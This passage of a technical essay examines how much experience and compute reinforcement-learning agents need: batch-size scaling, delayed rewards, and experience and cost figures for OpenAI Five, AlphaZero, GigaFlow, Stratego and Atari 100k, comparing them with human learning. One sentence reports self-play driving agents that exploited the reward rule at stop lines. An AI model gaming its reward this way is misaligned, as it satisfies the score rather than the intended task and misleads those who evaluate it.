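If a laboratory runs 10,000 copies at ordinary speed, each update averages over 10,000 times as much experience as with one copy. But the update doesn't improve the policy 10,000 times as much.

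A gradient from a few minutes of play is mostly noise. The agent may have won a fight because its opponent blundered, but the update will still reinforce whatever the agent was doing. Averaging over more play reduces this error in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of independent experience. Once the error is small compared with the true gradient, more play barely improves the update.

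McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the number of updates that training takes to reach some level of skill, and E the number of examples it uses, which for an agent means steps of experience. Let S_min be the fewest updates that would suffice with unlimited experience per update, and E_min the least experience that would suffice with unlimited updates. Then

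(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size, B_crit. Since E is just S multiplied by the batch size B, the formula splits into two:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

If there are enough machines to gather each batch in the same time, S determines the wall-clock time and E determines most of the monetary cost.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Experience needed |
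|---|---|---|
| One tenth of B_crit | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 × S_min | 101 × E_min |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum time and twice the minimum experience. It is 5.5 times as fast as training with a batch a tenth as large, and requires less than twice as much experience. Multiplying the batch by ten again requires 5.5 times as much experience and cuts the time by less than half.

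A laboratory can estimate B_crit during a run from the "gradient noise scale". In its simple form, this is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all the weights and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. McCandlish and colleagues compared it with full training runs and found that it usually predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The values they report range from about 20 images, for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for Dota 2.

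They expected hard tasks to have larger values because the situations are more varied and because, when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, a single episode is weak evidence about which action that was. Both reasons apply especially to agents. The value also grows during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. At first, the agent can learn from almost any game of Dota that standing still is a mistake. Later, the remaining improvements are small, and the evidence from one game may support a change that the evidence from the next goes against.

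For five-a-side Dota, however, the 10 million figure comes only from a noise measurement, because a full comparison of training runs at different batch sizes would have taken too much compute.

### From Dota to mathematics problems

Berner and colleagues did run a smaller test of this kind, covering roughly the first week of training. They compared batches of 123,000 and 983,000 steps. With eight times as much experience in each update, the agent needed about 40% as many updates to reach a fixed level of skill, so it used 3.2 times as much experience in all. The larger batch was still worthwhile because it saved time. Their final training run used it and took two months, and they estimate that the smaller batch would have needed five or more.

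By the formula, a 2.5-fold reduction in updates from an eightfold batch implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 steps at that stage, far below the 10 million suggested by the noise measurement. Even an unlimited supply of extra games would then have cut the number of updates by only about another fifth. The test covered early training, when small batches are most effective, and Berner and colleagues saw signs that the benefit of larger batches grew as the agent improved. The two estimates may also use different units, since each step contains observations for five heroes.

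They also kept the same learning rate, which sets the size of the change that each update makes. A more accurate gradient justifies a larger change, so keeping the rate fixed wastes part of the extra experience. Li and colleagues have since shown how much this matters. They took a language model already trained on a large body of text, trained it further by trial and error on mathematics problems, and counted how many answers it had to write before it scored about 77% on two years of the AIME, an American school competition. Every run used the same hardware and, except where marked, a learning rate raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

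| Answers per update | Updates | Answers in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 2,048, learning rate unchanged | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Pooling was close to perfect between 1,024 and 8,192 answers per batch. The eightfold larger batch needed an eighth of the updates and no extra experience, whereas the same increase reduced OpenAI Five's updates only by a factor of 2.5. Somewhere above 8,192, larger batches stopped being as efficient, and the model needed 60% more answers. When the learning rate was unchanged, even doubling the batch required two thirds more experience, so some of OpenAI Five's shortfall may have come from tuning rather than from Dota.

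The hours fell by only 29% because the same machines had to generate just as many answers. A laboratory that also had eight times as many machines might have finished several times sooner. Li and colleagues cite an image classifier whose training time fell from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256, with a batch 32 times as large and no loss of accuracy. Their own figures are less precise than they appear, because they tested the model only at intervals, and a run of six updates has few points at which to test it. Writing an answer to a mathematics problem is also a much shorter task than playing a game of Dota.

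Researchers have measured the limit most often for plain text prediction. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens in a run of 10.4 billion tokens caused almost no loss of quality, given the right learning rate for each batch size. The limit rises during training, so a good schedule starts with small batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly at several points in training and increased the batch size to match. With 43% fewer updates, their one-billion-weight model reached a slightly better result than the original run.

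The limit also rises with the total amount of data, though more slowly than the data does. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024,

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47,

where B* is the critical batch size in tokens and D is the total number of tokens in training. For 10.4 billion tokens it gives a batch of about 1.2 million, and for 152 billion about 4.1 million. If D grows 100-fold, the largest efficient batch grows about ninefold, and the remaining factor of about eleven has to come from more updates, one after another. Nobody has established such a law for agents. If something like it holds for them, a skill that takes 100 times as much experience will also take about ten times as many updates, even for a laboratory that can afford any number of copies.

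### When the result comes only at the end

So far the copies have delivered experience as fast as the updates could use it. Now suppose that an agent practises tasks that take eight hours each, in a world that runs at real time, and that the training algorithm waits for the result before it changes anything. All the copies start together, finish together and contribute to one round of learning. The number of rounds is

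rounds = wall-clock time × speed per copy ÷ length of an episode.

A 90-day run therefore has 90 × 24 / 8 = 270 rounds. If each task takes a month, it has only three rounds. Running 10,000 copies makes each round more informative but doesn't add rounds. If the skill needs at least 1,000 updates and each round provides one, the run will fail whatever its budget.

Whether 270 rounds is too few depends on how much the agent already knows. Li and colleagues' model needed only 15 updates, but it had already learned much mathematics from text. OpenAI Five started from nothing. One of its games could take up to two hours at the training speed, so if each round had waited for its games to finish, two months would have allowed about 720 rounds. At one new version a minute, two months would allow more than 80,000.

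An algorithm can make several updates in each round by reusing the same experience, as the salamander's algorithm did in the first section. But OpenAI Five learned about half as fast when it used each piece of experience two or three times, and using it eight times risked keeping the agent from becoming competent at all.

Berner and colleagues got round the limit by not waiting for the end. Each game sent off its latest experience every 256 steps, which is 34 seconds of play or about a minute of real time. A fragment that short hardly ever includes the end of the game, so the algorithm needs a substitute for the missing result. It uses a value estimate V(s), a second output of the network that predicts how much reward is still to come from situation s. After each step it computes

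δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction for the new situation s′, minus the prediction for the old one. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the actions leading up to that moment become more likely. OpenAI Five's algorithm adds up these surprises over the steps that follow an action, and gives each one about 5% less weight than the one before. A surprise 60 steps later, after eight seconds of play, counts for about a twentieth, so little is lost by cutting the record after 256 steps.

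Credit for longer plans comes through V. The network first learns that positions just before a victory are good, then that the positions leading to those are good, and so on backwards through the game. This takes many updates, but they can happen every few seconds instead of every two hours.

The method worked over several minutes of play. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a reward horizon of about 180 seconds and continued training it with longer ones. It won more often with every increase up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains were shrinking by then. Eight hours is at least 40 times longer than that. Their agent also received small rewards along the way, such as for gathering resources, which they report were important. A software project graded only at the end provides no such intermediate rewards, and V can't learn anything about the eighth hour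 until some copy has reached it.

Another way to avoid waiting is to stagger the copies. If one group starts every minute, then after the first eight hours a group finishes every minute, and updates can be as frequent as needed. But each update relies on decisions the policy made up to eight hours earlier, when its weights were different. An early version of OpenAI Five's system worked somewhat like this. It collected whole games, so the experience was sometimes hours old and thousands of updates behind, and the gradients were often useless or destructive. Even in the improved system, a lag of about eight versions, which was only minutes in a project of many months, slowed learning considerably.

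Stale experience does harm because it describes someone else's mistakes. If the old policy lost fights by retreating too late, and the new one no longer gets into those fights, then a lesson about retreating is of little use to it and may undo something better. Training algorithms usually compensate by multiplying each action's influence by

π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

the probability that the new policy would choose action a in situation s, divided by the probability under the old one. The correction works well while the two policies are similar, and becomes erratic as they drift apart. How much delay is tolerable therefore depends on the algorithm and on how quickly the policy is changing. Li and colleagues let their model continue half-written answers across updates and still got the results above, and they point to work by Hilton and colleagues on a variant of a standard algorithm that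 copes better with old data. Experience from eight hours ago is harmless if the policy has barely changed since, but a policy that barely changes in eight hours won't learn much in 90 days.

Resets like those in Go-Explore are a cleaner solution where the simulator allows them. Half the copies could start from a half-finished task and practise only the last hour. A live website doesn't allow such resets.

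### Would a brain-like learner be able to pool its experience?

All of these measurements come from neural networks that learn from gradients. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects advanced AI to use learning algorithms closer to the brain's, has asked whether copies of a brain-like learner could pool their experience at all. In his example, ten copies of a model with roughly the mind of an eight-year-old each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asks whether what they learned could be combined into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn.

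Byrnes took a position between two experts he imagined disagreeing about whether a brain-like learner could merge the experience of parallel copies. The machine-learning engineer says the field has done this for years, and the biologist says no brain has ever done it and there is every reason to doubt that one could. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about copies that learn subjects as different as trucks and baking, provided that they merge and split again often. But he thought some learning has to happen in order, since nobody understands exponentiation before multiplication. He could not say whether parallel copies would cut 30 years of experience to 15, five or two. His estimate of training time therefore kept the pessimistic assumption that a brain-like learner can't merge parallel experience, though he expected the truth to be better.

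The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that the speed of each copy hardly matters unless it is absurdly slow. Harder and more varied collections of tasks have noisier gradients and tolerate larger batches. A generally capable AI would presumably train on a vast number of hard tasks at once, so it could use almost as much parallel hardware as anyone could supply. He thought the biologist's answer assumed what it needed to prove. Animals can't split and merge, so we couldn't learn from their evolution whether their learning algorithms would allow it. Even if it were impossible to average what the copies had learned, a single learner could still study all their observations before its next move, much as a person facing a corridor of traps could learn from watching other people go first.

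Gwern's argument about merging is stronger than Byrnes's. Averaging gradients works so well because the copies have little time to diverge: OpenAI Five's learning machines combined their results every few seconds. Byrnes's ten children spend an hour apart, each changing its own brain, and nobody knows how to average ten brains. But a designer building such a learner could instead record what each copy saw and did, and use all ten recordings to train one set of weights. This requires a learning rule that can take in ten recordings at once, and whether the brain's own rule could do so is unknown, since each brain learns from a single stream of experience.

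Gwern's evidence is less directly relevant to Byrnes's point about order. A large critical batch size means each update can use a lot of experience, but training may still need many updates, because B_crit is the ratio E_min/S_min and a harder task can raise both. In the law for text prediction, the number of updates rises slightly faster than the batch size as training gets longer.

Some stages must therefore happen in order, but how long that takes depends on the length of each stage. For example, a course might have 1,000 lessons, each building on the one before. If each lesson takes at least a day in the simulated world, because the experiment it teaches lasts a day, the course takes nearly three years at real time, however many copies run. If each lesson instead consists of many short attempts, and enough copies can together complete them in one minute, the course takes about 17 hours.

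## How much experience and compute did agents trained from scratch need?

OpenAI Five started training in June 2018 with random weights and no human games to copy. Berner and colleagues report that the run that led to its 2–0 win over the world champions took 180 days of training, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. It used 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day.) When OpenAI announced the win, it said the agent had practiced for about 45,000 years of Dota.

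The agent won at a reduced version of the game. The teams chose from 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules bought the heroes' equipment and controlled the courier that delivers it. At every step, the policy received about 16,000 numbers instead of an image of the screen. These gave it nearly everything a human player could have found out, all at once, whereas a person has to click around the map. Rendering the screen for every training game would have multiplied the project's compute many times.

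### Checking the 45,000 years

The compute total gives a rough check on OpenAI's figure for experience. At 2 FLOP per weight for choosing an action and 6 for learning from it, a team of five heroes needs about 6.4 × 10^9 FLOP per step. OpenAI used each piece of experience about once, so dividing the total by the FLOP per step gives 10^13 steps of 0.133 seconds, or 44,000 years. If the total covers only the learning, the result is 59,000 years.

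These are years of one team's play. Both teams in a game usually supplied experience, so the games themselves would have lasted little more than half as long. The published figure is therefore roughly right, but it could be off by a factor of two depending on what OpenAI counted as a year of Dota.

A total of 45,000 years of play in 180 days is 250 years a day, or about 91,000 times real time. With each copy running at half real-time speed, that takes some 180,000 simultaneous games, which is consistent with Berner and colleagues' description of simulating "hundreds of thousands of instances".

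### What the second run cost

Much of the compute went on finding out how to train the agent. The team kept changing the network, the training settings and the game version, and more than twenty times they transferred the old weights to the new set-up so that training could continue. After the match, they trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights with the final code. After 150 petaFLOP/s-days, a fifth of the original total, Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If play scaled with compute, that is about 9,000 years of play.

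Berner and colleagues say that Rerun took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May and 12 June 2019, are only 25 days apart. Two months is more plausible because Rerun would then have averaged 2.5 petaFLOP/s, rather than the 6 petaFLOP/s needed to finish in 25 days. OpenAI Five averaged 4.3 petaFLOP/s on hardware that ranged from the same size as Rerun's to about three times as large.

At the 2026 prices in the first section, OpenAI Five's 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP would cost between $100,000 and $200,000 if the chips reached 40% utilisation. Running the games would cost far more. At half speed, 45,000 years of Dota would take 90,000 processor core-years if one core can run one game. At $0.015 per core-hour, that is about $12 million, or $6 million if OpenAI counted each team's play separately. Better chips for neural networks would do little to reduce this cost.

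### Board games, StarCraft, a robot hand and unfamiliar tasks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 140 million games of Go in 13 days. They used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Playing needed so many chips because AlphaZero simulated 800 continuations before each move. This search takes hundreds of times as much compute as a single pass through the network, but it also gives the network a better move to learn from. It requires a perfect simulator that the agent can consult while choosing a move, which is available for board games but not for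 most other tasks.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, started from human play rather than from scratch. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and found this data critical. They then trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, with some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. DeepMind said that agents in an earlier version, announced in January 2019, each had up to 200 years of experience. That is far less than OpenAI Five's total, but AlphaStar's agents had much less to discover because they had already copied human openings.

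In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy to turn the faces of a cube with a five-fingered robot hand, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The training system widened the range of simulated friction, sizes and weights whenever the policy had mastered the current range. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%.

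DeepMind trained its AdA agents to learn new tasks quickly (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). Training took place in a simulated 3D world that generates an enormous variety of tasks with different rules. The network's memory spans several attempts at a task, so a trained agent can use what happened on one attempt to do better on the next, often within a few tries, without any change to its weights. The test tasks were new to the agents but came from the same generator, so the agents were learning unfamiliar rules quickly in a familiar kind of world.

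### A trillion steps of driving

A team at Apple used a single machine to generate as much experience as these projects did. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, a simulator in which one policy controls up to 150 road users on each map. A full run covers more than a trillion steps, 1.6 billion kilometres and 9,500 years of driving in under ten days on eight A100 GPUs. The team reports a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts a full run at under $8,000.

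GigaFlow simulates driving at about 360,000 times real time, summed over all drivers. The policy made decisions for 2.6 million road users at a time. If those were all the road users in the simulation, each ran at about a seventh of real time and drove for only about 32 hours during the whole run. The 9,500 years of driving consist of millions of short stretches, which works because most driving mistakes have consequences within seconds.

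In the same run, agents needed much more practice to succeed reliably than to succeed for the first time. In one test, a blocked motorway forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 10^8 steps, about a year of driving, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10^10 steps, or 95 years, cars in the farthest lane sometimes managed to merge. It took 10^11 steps, or 950 years, for all the cars to get through reliably. The team found that many other skills took between 10^11 and 10^12 steps.

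The finished policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which is built from recorded traffic, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 15 and blamed bad starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. They were judging their own policy, but they published the videos, so readers can check. They also reported 3 million kilometres between incidents, but that figure comes from GigaFlow itself, where all the other drivers are the same policy with its settings adjusted to favour safety, so it can't be compared with the roughly 829,000 kilometres that American drivers cover per police-reported crash.

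### Superhuman play for a few thousand dollars

Stratego is a board game in which players can't see what the opposing pieces are. Around 2022, a DeepMind project that cost millions of dollars in computation failed to beat the best human players. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, an agent that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They used 16 H100 GPUs for a week to train the policy, then 4 for another four days to train a second network that predicts what the hidden pieces are. The total of about 3,100 GPU-hours would cost about $5,200 at the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, in line with the few thousand dollars they report.

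The cost of training fell much more than the amount of experience did. The agent still finished 163 million games, with 208 billion steps in all. If each step is one move and each move takes three seconds (the free allowance per move in online play), that is about 20,000 years of Stratego.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for a strategy game in which two armies search for each other's base under fog. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, without human games or a league. It led the public rankings for ten weeks and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. At $4.50 a GPU-hour, the final run would cost about $3,000. OpenAI Five cost far more to train, partly because Dota is a far more complex game than Generals.io.

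| Run | Source | Experience | Wall-clock time | Hardware or compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Silver and colleagues | 44 million games | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs to play, 16 to train | Beat the program Stockfish 155–6, with 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, Go | Silver and colleagues | 140 million games | 13 days | Same | Won 61% of games against its predecessor |
| OpenAI Five | Berner and colleagues; OpenAI for the years | 45,000 years | 180 days over ten months | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
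| Rerun of OpenAI Five | Berner and colleagues | about 9,000 years (calculated from compute) | 2 months | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Won over 98% against OpenAI Five |
| AlphaStar (began with human replays) | Vinyals and colleagues; DeepMind for the years | up to 200 years per agent (earlier version) | 44 days | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Robot hand | Akkaya and colleagues | 13,000 years | several months | 64 V100 GPUs, about 29,000 processor cores | Solved 20% of the hardest scrambles |
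| GigaFlow | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 9,500 years | under 10 days | 8 A100s | Best on three driving benchmarks |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Sokota and colleagues | 163 million games | 7 days, plus 4 for the second network | 16 H100s, then 4 | Beat the top player 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues | about 650 years (calculated) | 7 days | 4 GPUs | First in ten weekly rankings |

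The Generals.io figure assumes half a second per turn, as in the public game, and 39,000 rounds of training, the last point at which Straka and colleagues compared versions of their large runs. Most rows cover only the final training run, not the failed attempts and tuning before it. OpenAI Five's row includes most of that earlier work, which is why its figure is five times Rerun's.

### Faster simulators or better algorithms?

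The closest comparison is between the two Stratego projects, which tackled the same game about three years apart. Sokota and colleagues put their training run at roughly 1/500 of the earlier project's compute cost and 1/30 of its games. Playing 30 times fewer games would alone have cut the cost 30-fold. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from making each game cheaper, through a simulator that runs on the GPU, newer chips and a training method that skips most of the moves. This split is crude, and it understates the improvement in learning because the new agent is also much stronger.

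To decide which moves to skip, the algorithm calculates each move's advantage after a batch of games. As in OpenAI Five's training, the advantage is the weighted sum of the surprises that followed the move. The algorithm skips moves with an advantage close to zero because they would barely change the network, and these include nearly every move in a game that is already decided. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80% of their agents' driving experience this way, and Straka and colleagues discarded 75% of theirs. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that the filter made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and reduced the number of games the agent needed.

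Straka and colleagues' measurements separate the filter's effect from the simulator's more precisely. On the same 64-thread processor, their new simulator runs 78 times as fast as their old one, and on an H200 GPU it runs about 4,900 times as fast as the old one did on the processor. Training sped up far less, by a factor of about four from the new simulator and a further factor of about two from the filter. Each training round uses 262,144 turns per GPU, which the new simulator produces in around a tenth of a second. The old one would have needed 30 seconds on the whole processor. With the new simulator, a round takes about 20 seconds without the filter and about 9 with it. With the old simulator, a filtered round would have taken roughly 39 seconds.

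For driving, simulators are still getting faster. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, report 2.8 million driver-steps a second on an eight-GPU machine. They list GigaFlow at 530,000, although GigaFlow's own figure of 4.4 billion steps an hour is 1.2 million a second, so the true ratio may be nearer two than five. Their policy has 3.5 million weights, against GigaFlow's six million, and they trained it from scratch on 16 A100s. It scored 94.19 out of 100 on a nuPlan test where GigaFlow scored 93.8. (The drives that people actually made score only 82 when replayed there, partly because a recording can't react when the simulated traffic does something new. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy drives better than a person.)

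When algorithms are compared in the same simulator, the simulator can't explain the differences between them. In the 15-minute humanoid training from the second section, Seo and colleagues compared their two algorithms with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, GigaFlow and the Generals.io agent. On the same GPU and with the same simulated robots, both learned to follow walking commands much faster than PPO, which struggled with the harsher shoves. Unlike PPO, the two algorithms reuse stored experience.

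A filter discards experience to save on updates, so it helps when the world takes little compute to run and the network takes a lot to train. Reusing experience helps in the opposite case. Wu and colleagues describe their filter as trading data efficiency for compute efficiency. Straka and colleagues found that filtered and unfiltered agents learned about equally fast per turn, so their filter would save almost nothing in a world that runs only at real time. Much of the recent fall in cost would not carry over to such a world, though the 30-fold cut in the number of Stratego games would if its causes apply to other tasks.

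### What the successful runs have in common

In all of these projects, a computer could calculate the agent's score without a human judge. In board games and Generals.io, the score depends only on who won. Dota needed small extra rewards during the game, and GigaFlow's drivers receive a weighted sum of rewards for reaching goals, staying in lane and not crashing. Straka and colleagues tested the effect of extra rewards in Generals.io. After a day of training, agents with extra rewards led those without by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After two days the lead had shrunk to 90 points, so more experience partly made up for the lack of extra rewards.

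Simulations were also easy to reset, and designers could choose where each episode began, which nobody can do with a live business or a class of schoolchildren. A Generals.io agent that plays at random almost never finds the enemy base, so it would learn almost nothing from a win-or-lose reward. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them further apart in five stages, up to 28 cells. In Stratego, each simulated board restarts as soon as its game ends. GigaFlow puts its cars at random places on the road and gives them random destinations.

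The simulated worlds were narrow, and apart from the robot hand's cameras and AdA's 3D scenes, the agents received structured data instead of images. Wu and colleagues say that simulators that draw realistic streets run at tens of frames a second. At 30 frames a second, with one driver per simulator, GigaFlow's trillion steps would take a single GPU about 1,000 years. Finishing in ten days would take nearly 40,000 GPUs and, at $2.35 per GPU-hour, cost about $22 million instead of $8,000. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that realistic sensors would greatly increase the compute needed for each step, but they expect to keep training time down by using more machines. That is feasible for driving, where experience splits easily into short stretches.

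### Where the trained agents failed

Five days after OpenAI Five beat the champions, OpenAI let the public play it online for four days to test whether it could cope with unusual play, which a single match against champions can't show. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, often because they were losing. Without these games, its win rate was still 99.0%. Its 42 defeats were to 29 of the 3,193 teams. By this test, it nearly always coped with unusual play with the 17 heroes it could play.

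An opponent trained to find weaknesses is a harder test than strangers trying to win over one weekend. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although it played poorly by normal standards and amateurs could beat it. It steered KataGo into positions that strong players never create, so KataGo had hardly practised them. Ataraxos held up better against Niemeijer, who had three weeks and 20 games to adapt and look for a weakness, and won once. But he was only one player, and he had no program to help him search.

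Driving policies have a similar problem, because they practise among copies of themselves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers for up to 10^11 steps and tested them among copies of themselves and among rule-based cars. More training alone didn't close the gap in collision rates between the two kinds of traffic. The paper credits GigaFlow with a better solution, in which each simulated driver weighs speed, comfort and safety differently, so the policy meets cautious and reckless drivers during training. Wu and colleagues add construction sites, crashed cars, jaywalkers and vehicles that follow fixed rules. Their policy scored 71 out of 100 on a test of such rare situations, compared with 64 for the best earlier system. That is still far below its 94 in ordinary traffic, even though it had practised scenes like those in the test.

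A team building on GigaFlow's ideas trained AI drivers on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, but they did worse than GigaFlow's on two benchmarks. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) attributes this partly to drivers that ignored stop signs, exploited the reward rule at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. GigaFlow's results come entirely from simulation, but the Tartu team hopes to put such a policy on the city's real roads.

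## How much less experience do people need, and why?

According to British government figures, the average learner driver has about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before passing the test. GigaFlow's policy drove for 9,500 years, or 83 million hours, which is more than a million times as long. But the policy started with random weights, while the learner is at least 17, has spent years as a passenger, already knows what a pedestrian is and has an instructor in the next seat.

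The million-fold gap therefore comes from comparing a person learning one new task with a network learning everything it knows. Counting the learner's whole life reduces the gap to a few hundred-fold, though most of those 17 years had little to do with driving. There are better measurements for old video games, language, and puzzles that nobody has seen before.

### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of data efficiency is Atari 100k, in which a separate network learns each of 26 Atari 2600 games from random weights. According to *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), the agent gets 100,000 environment steps and holds each action for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames. At 60 frames a second, that is an hour and 51 minutes of play. Researchers who aren't testing data efficiency allow far more. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with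 Discovered Options* (2026), for example, uses 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play.

The human scores go back to DeepMind's *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each with the sound off, and the team averaged the scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits Mnih and colleagues for its human scores, while other work takes them from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues. Either way, "human level" here means the level a practised player reaches in an afternoon, which is well below the record holders and is based on very few people.

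To compare games with different scoring, researchers calculate

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which gives 0 for random play and 1 for the human tester. In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent that scores 17 gets 0.53.

Results vary widely from game to game. With the reference scores above, the method in *NASDAQ* (2026) gets 6.2 in *Boxing*, 0.14 in *Alien* and 0.03 in *Bank Heist*. Since a few games like *Boxing* would dominate a plain average, researchers often drop the best and worst quarters of all runs and average the rest (the interquartile mean).

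In 2019, SimPLe, the method that introduced the test, had a median score of about 0.14, far below the human tester. EfficientZero (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was the first to reach human level, with an interquartile mean of about 1.02, and BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"; Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) got about 1.05. There has been less progress since. EfficientZero V2 raised the median to about 1.3 in 2024, and Simulus, a 2025 method that trains agents in a learned world model, has an interquartile mean of about 1. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports 0.96 for a new variant of BBF in a setting that uses less compute, where plain BBF scored 0.84.

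After two hours of play, the best agents trained from scratch do about as well at a typical Atari game as a person who has practised for two hours, even though the person also has decades of other experience. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people often play these games passably within minutes, which can't be seen from a score taken after two hours, and because researchers have spent years tuning their methods on the same 26 games.

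### Using each step many times

BBF gets most of its data efficiency from replaying stored experience. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each time the agent acts, the program stores the situation, the action, the reward r and the next situation s′. An update later draws some of these records and moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

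the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The calculation uses the network's current opinion about the best next action, so it still makes sense if an older and worse policy chose the original one. OpenAI Five's algorithm improved the probabilities of the actions it had actually taken, which is partly why it tolerated so little reuse.

The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. DQN, the 2015 DeepMind agent, made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Each update drew 32 records, so DQN used each step about eight times. BBF also draws 32 records per update, so it uses each step about 64 times at a ratio of 2 and about 256 times at a ratio of 8, its best setting.

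With that much repetition, a network can fit its early experience so closely that it stops learning from anything later. To prevent this, BBF periodically resets some of its weights and retrains them on the stored records. It also learns to predict its own internal description of the next few situations, so it can learn from a record even when the score doesn't change.

All this replay takes compute. Feigenbaum and colleagues tried two ways of using more of it on the same two hours of play. One was to widen BBF's network. The other was to train five separate networks and average their estimates, so that their individual errors partly cancelled out.

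| Agent (two updates per step) | Weights | Score (interquartile mean) | GPU-hours relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| Five averaged networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The five networks take more than five times the compute because each learns from the average of all five estimates, which requires 25 passes per update instead of one. Eight times the compute produced a gain of 0.12, and the new agent beat BBF in only 15 of the 26 games. The wider network did worse than the original, probably because it overfitted.

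EfficientZero instead plans its moves using two networks. One turns the screen into a compact description, and the other predicts how each action would change that description and what reward would follow. Before each move, it uses these predictions to try out 50 continuations, much as AlphaZero does with the real rules of chess. It also searches stored positions again with its improved network, so it can learn more from them than it did the first time. Each imagined step requires another pass through a network, which adds to the running time. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF matched EfficientZero's scores in at most a quarter of the running time.

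### The frugal method can be the slow one

How long a run takes depends on both kinds of work. If simulation and updates alternate,

wall-clock time = N/v + U × τ,

where N is the number of environment steps, v the number of steps per second from all copies together, U the number of updates and τ the time each update takes.

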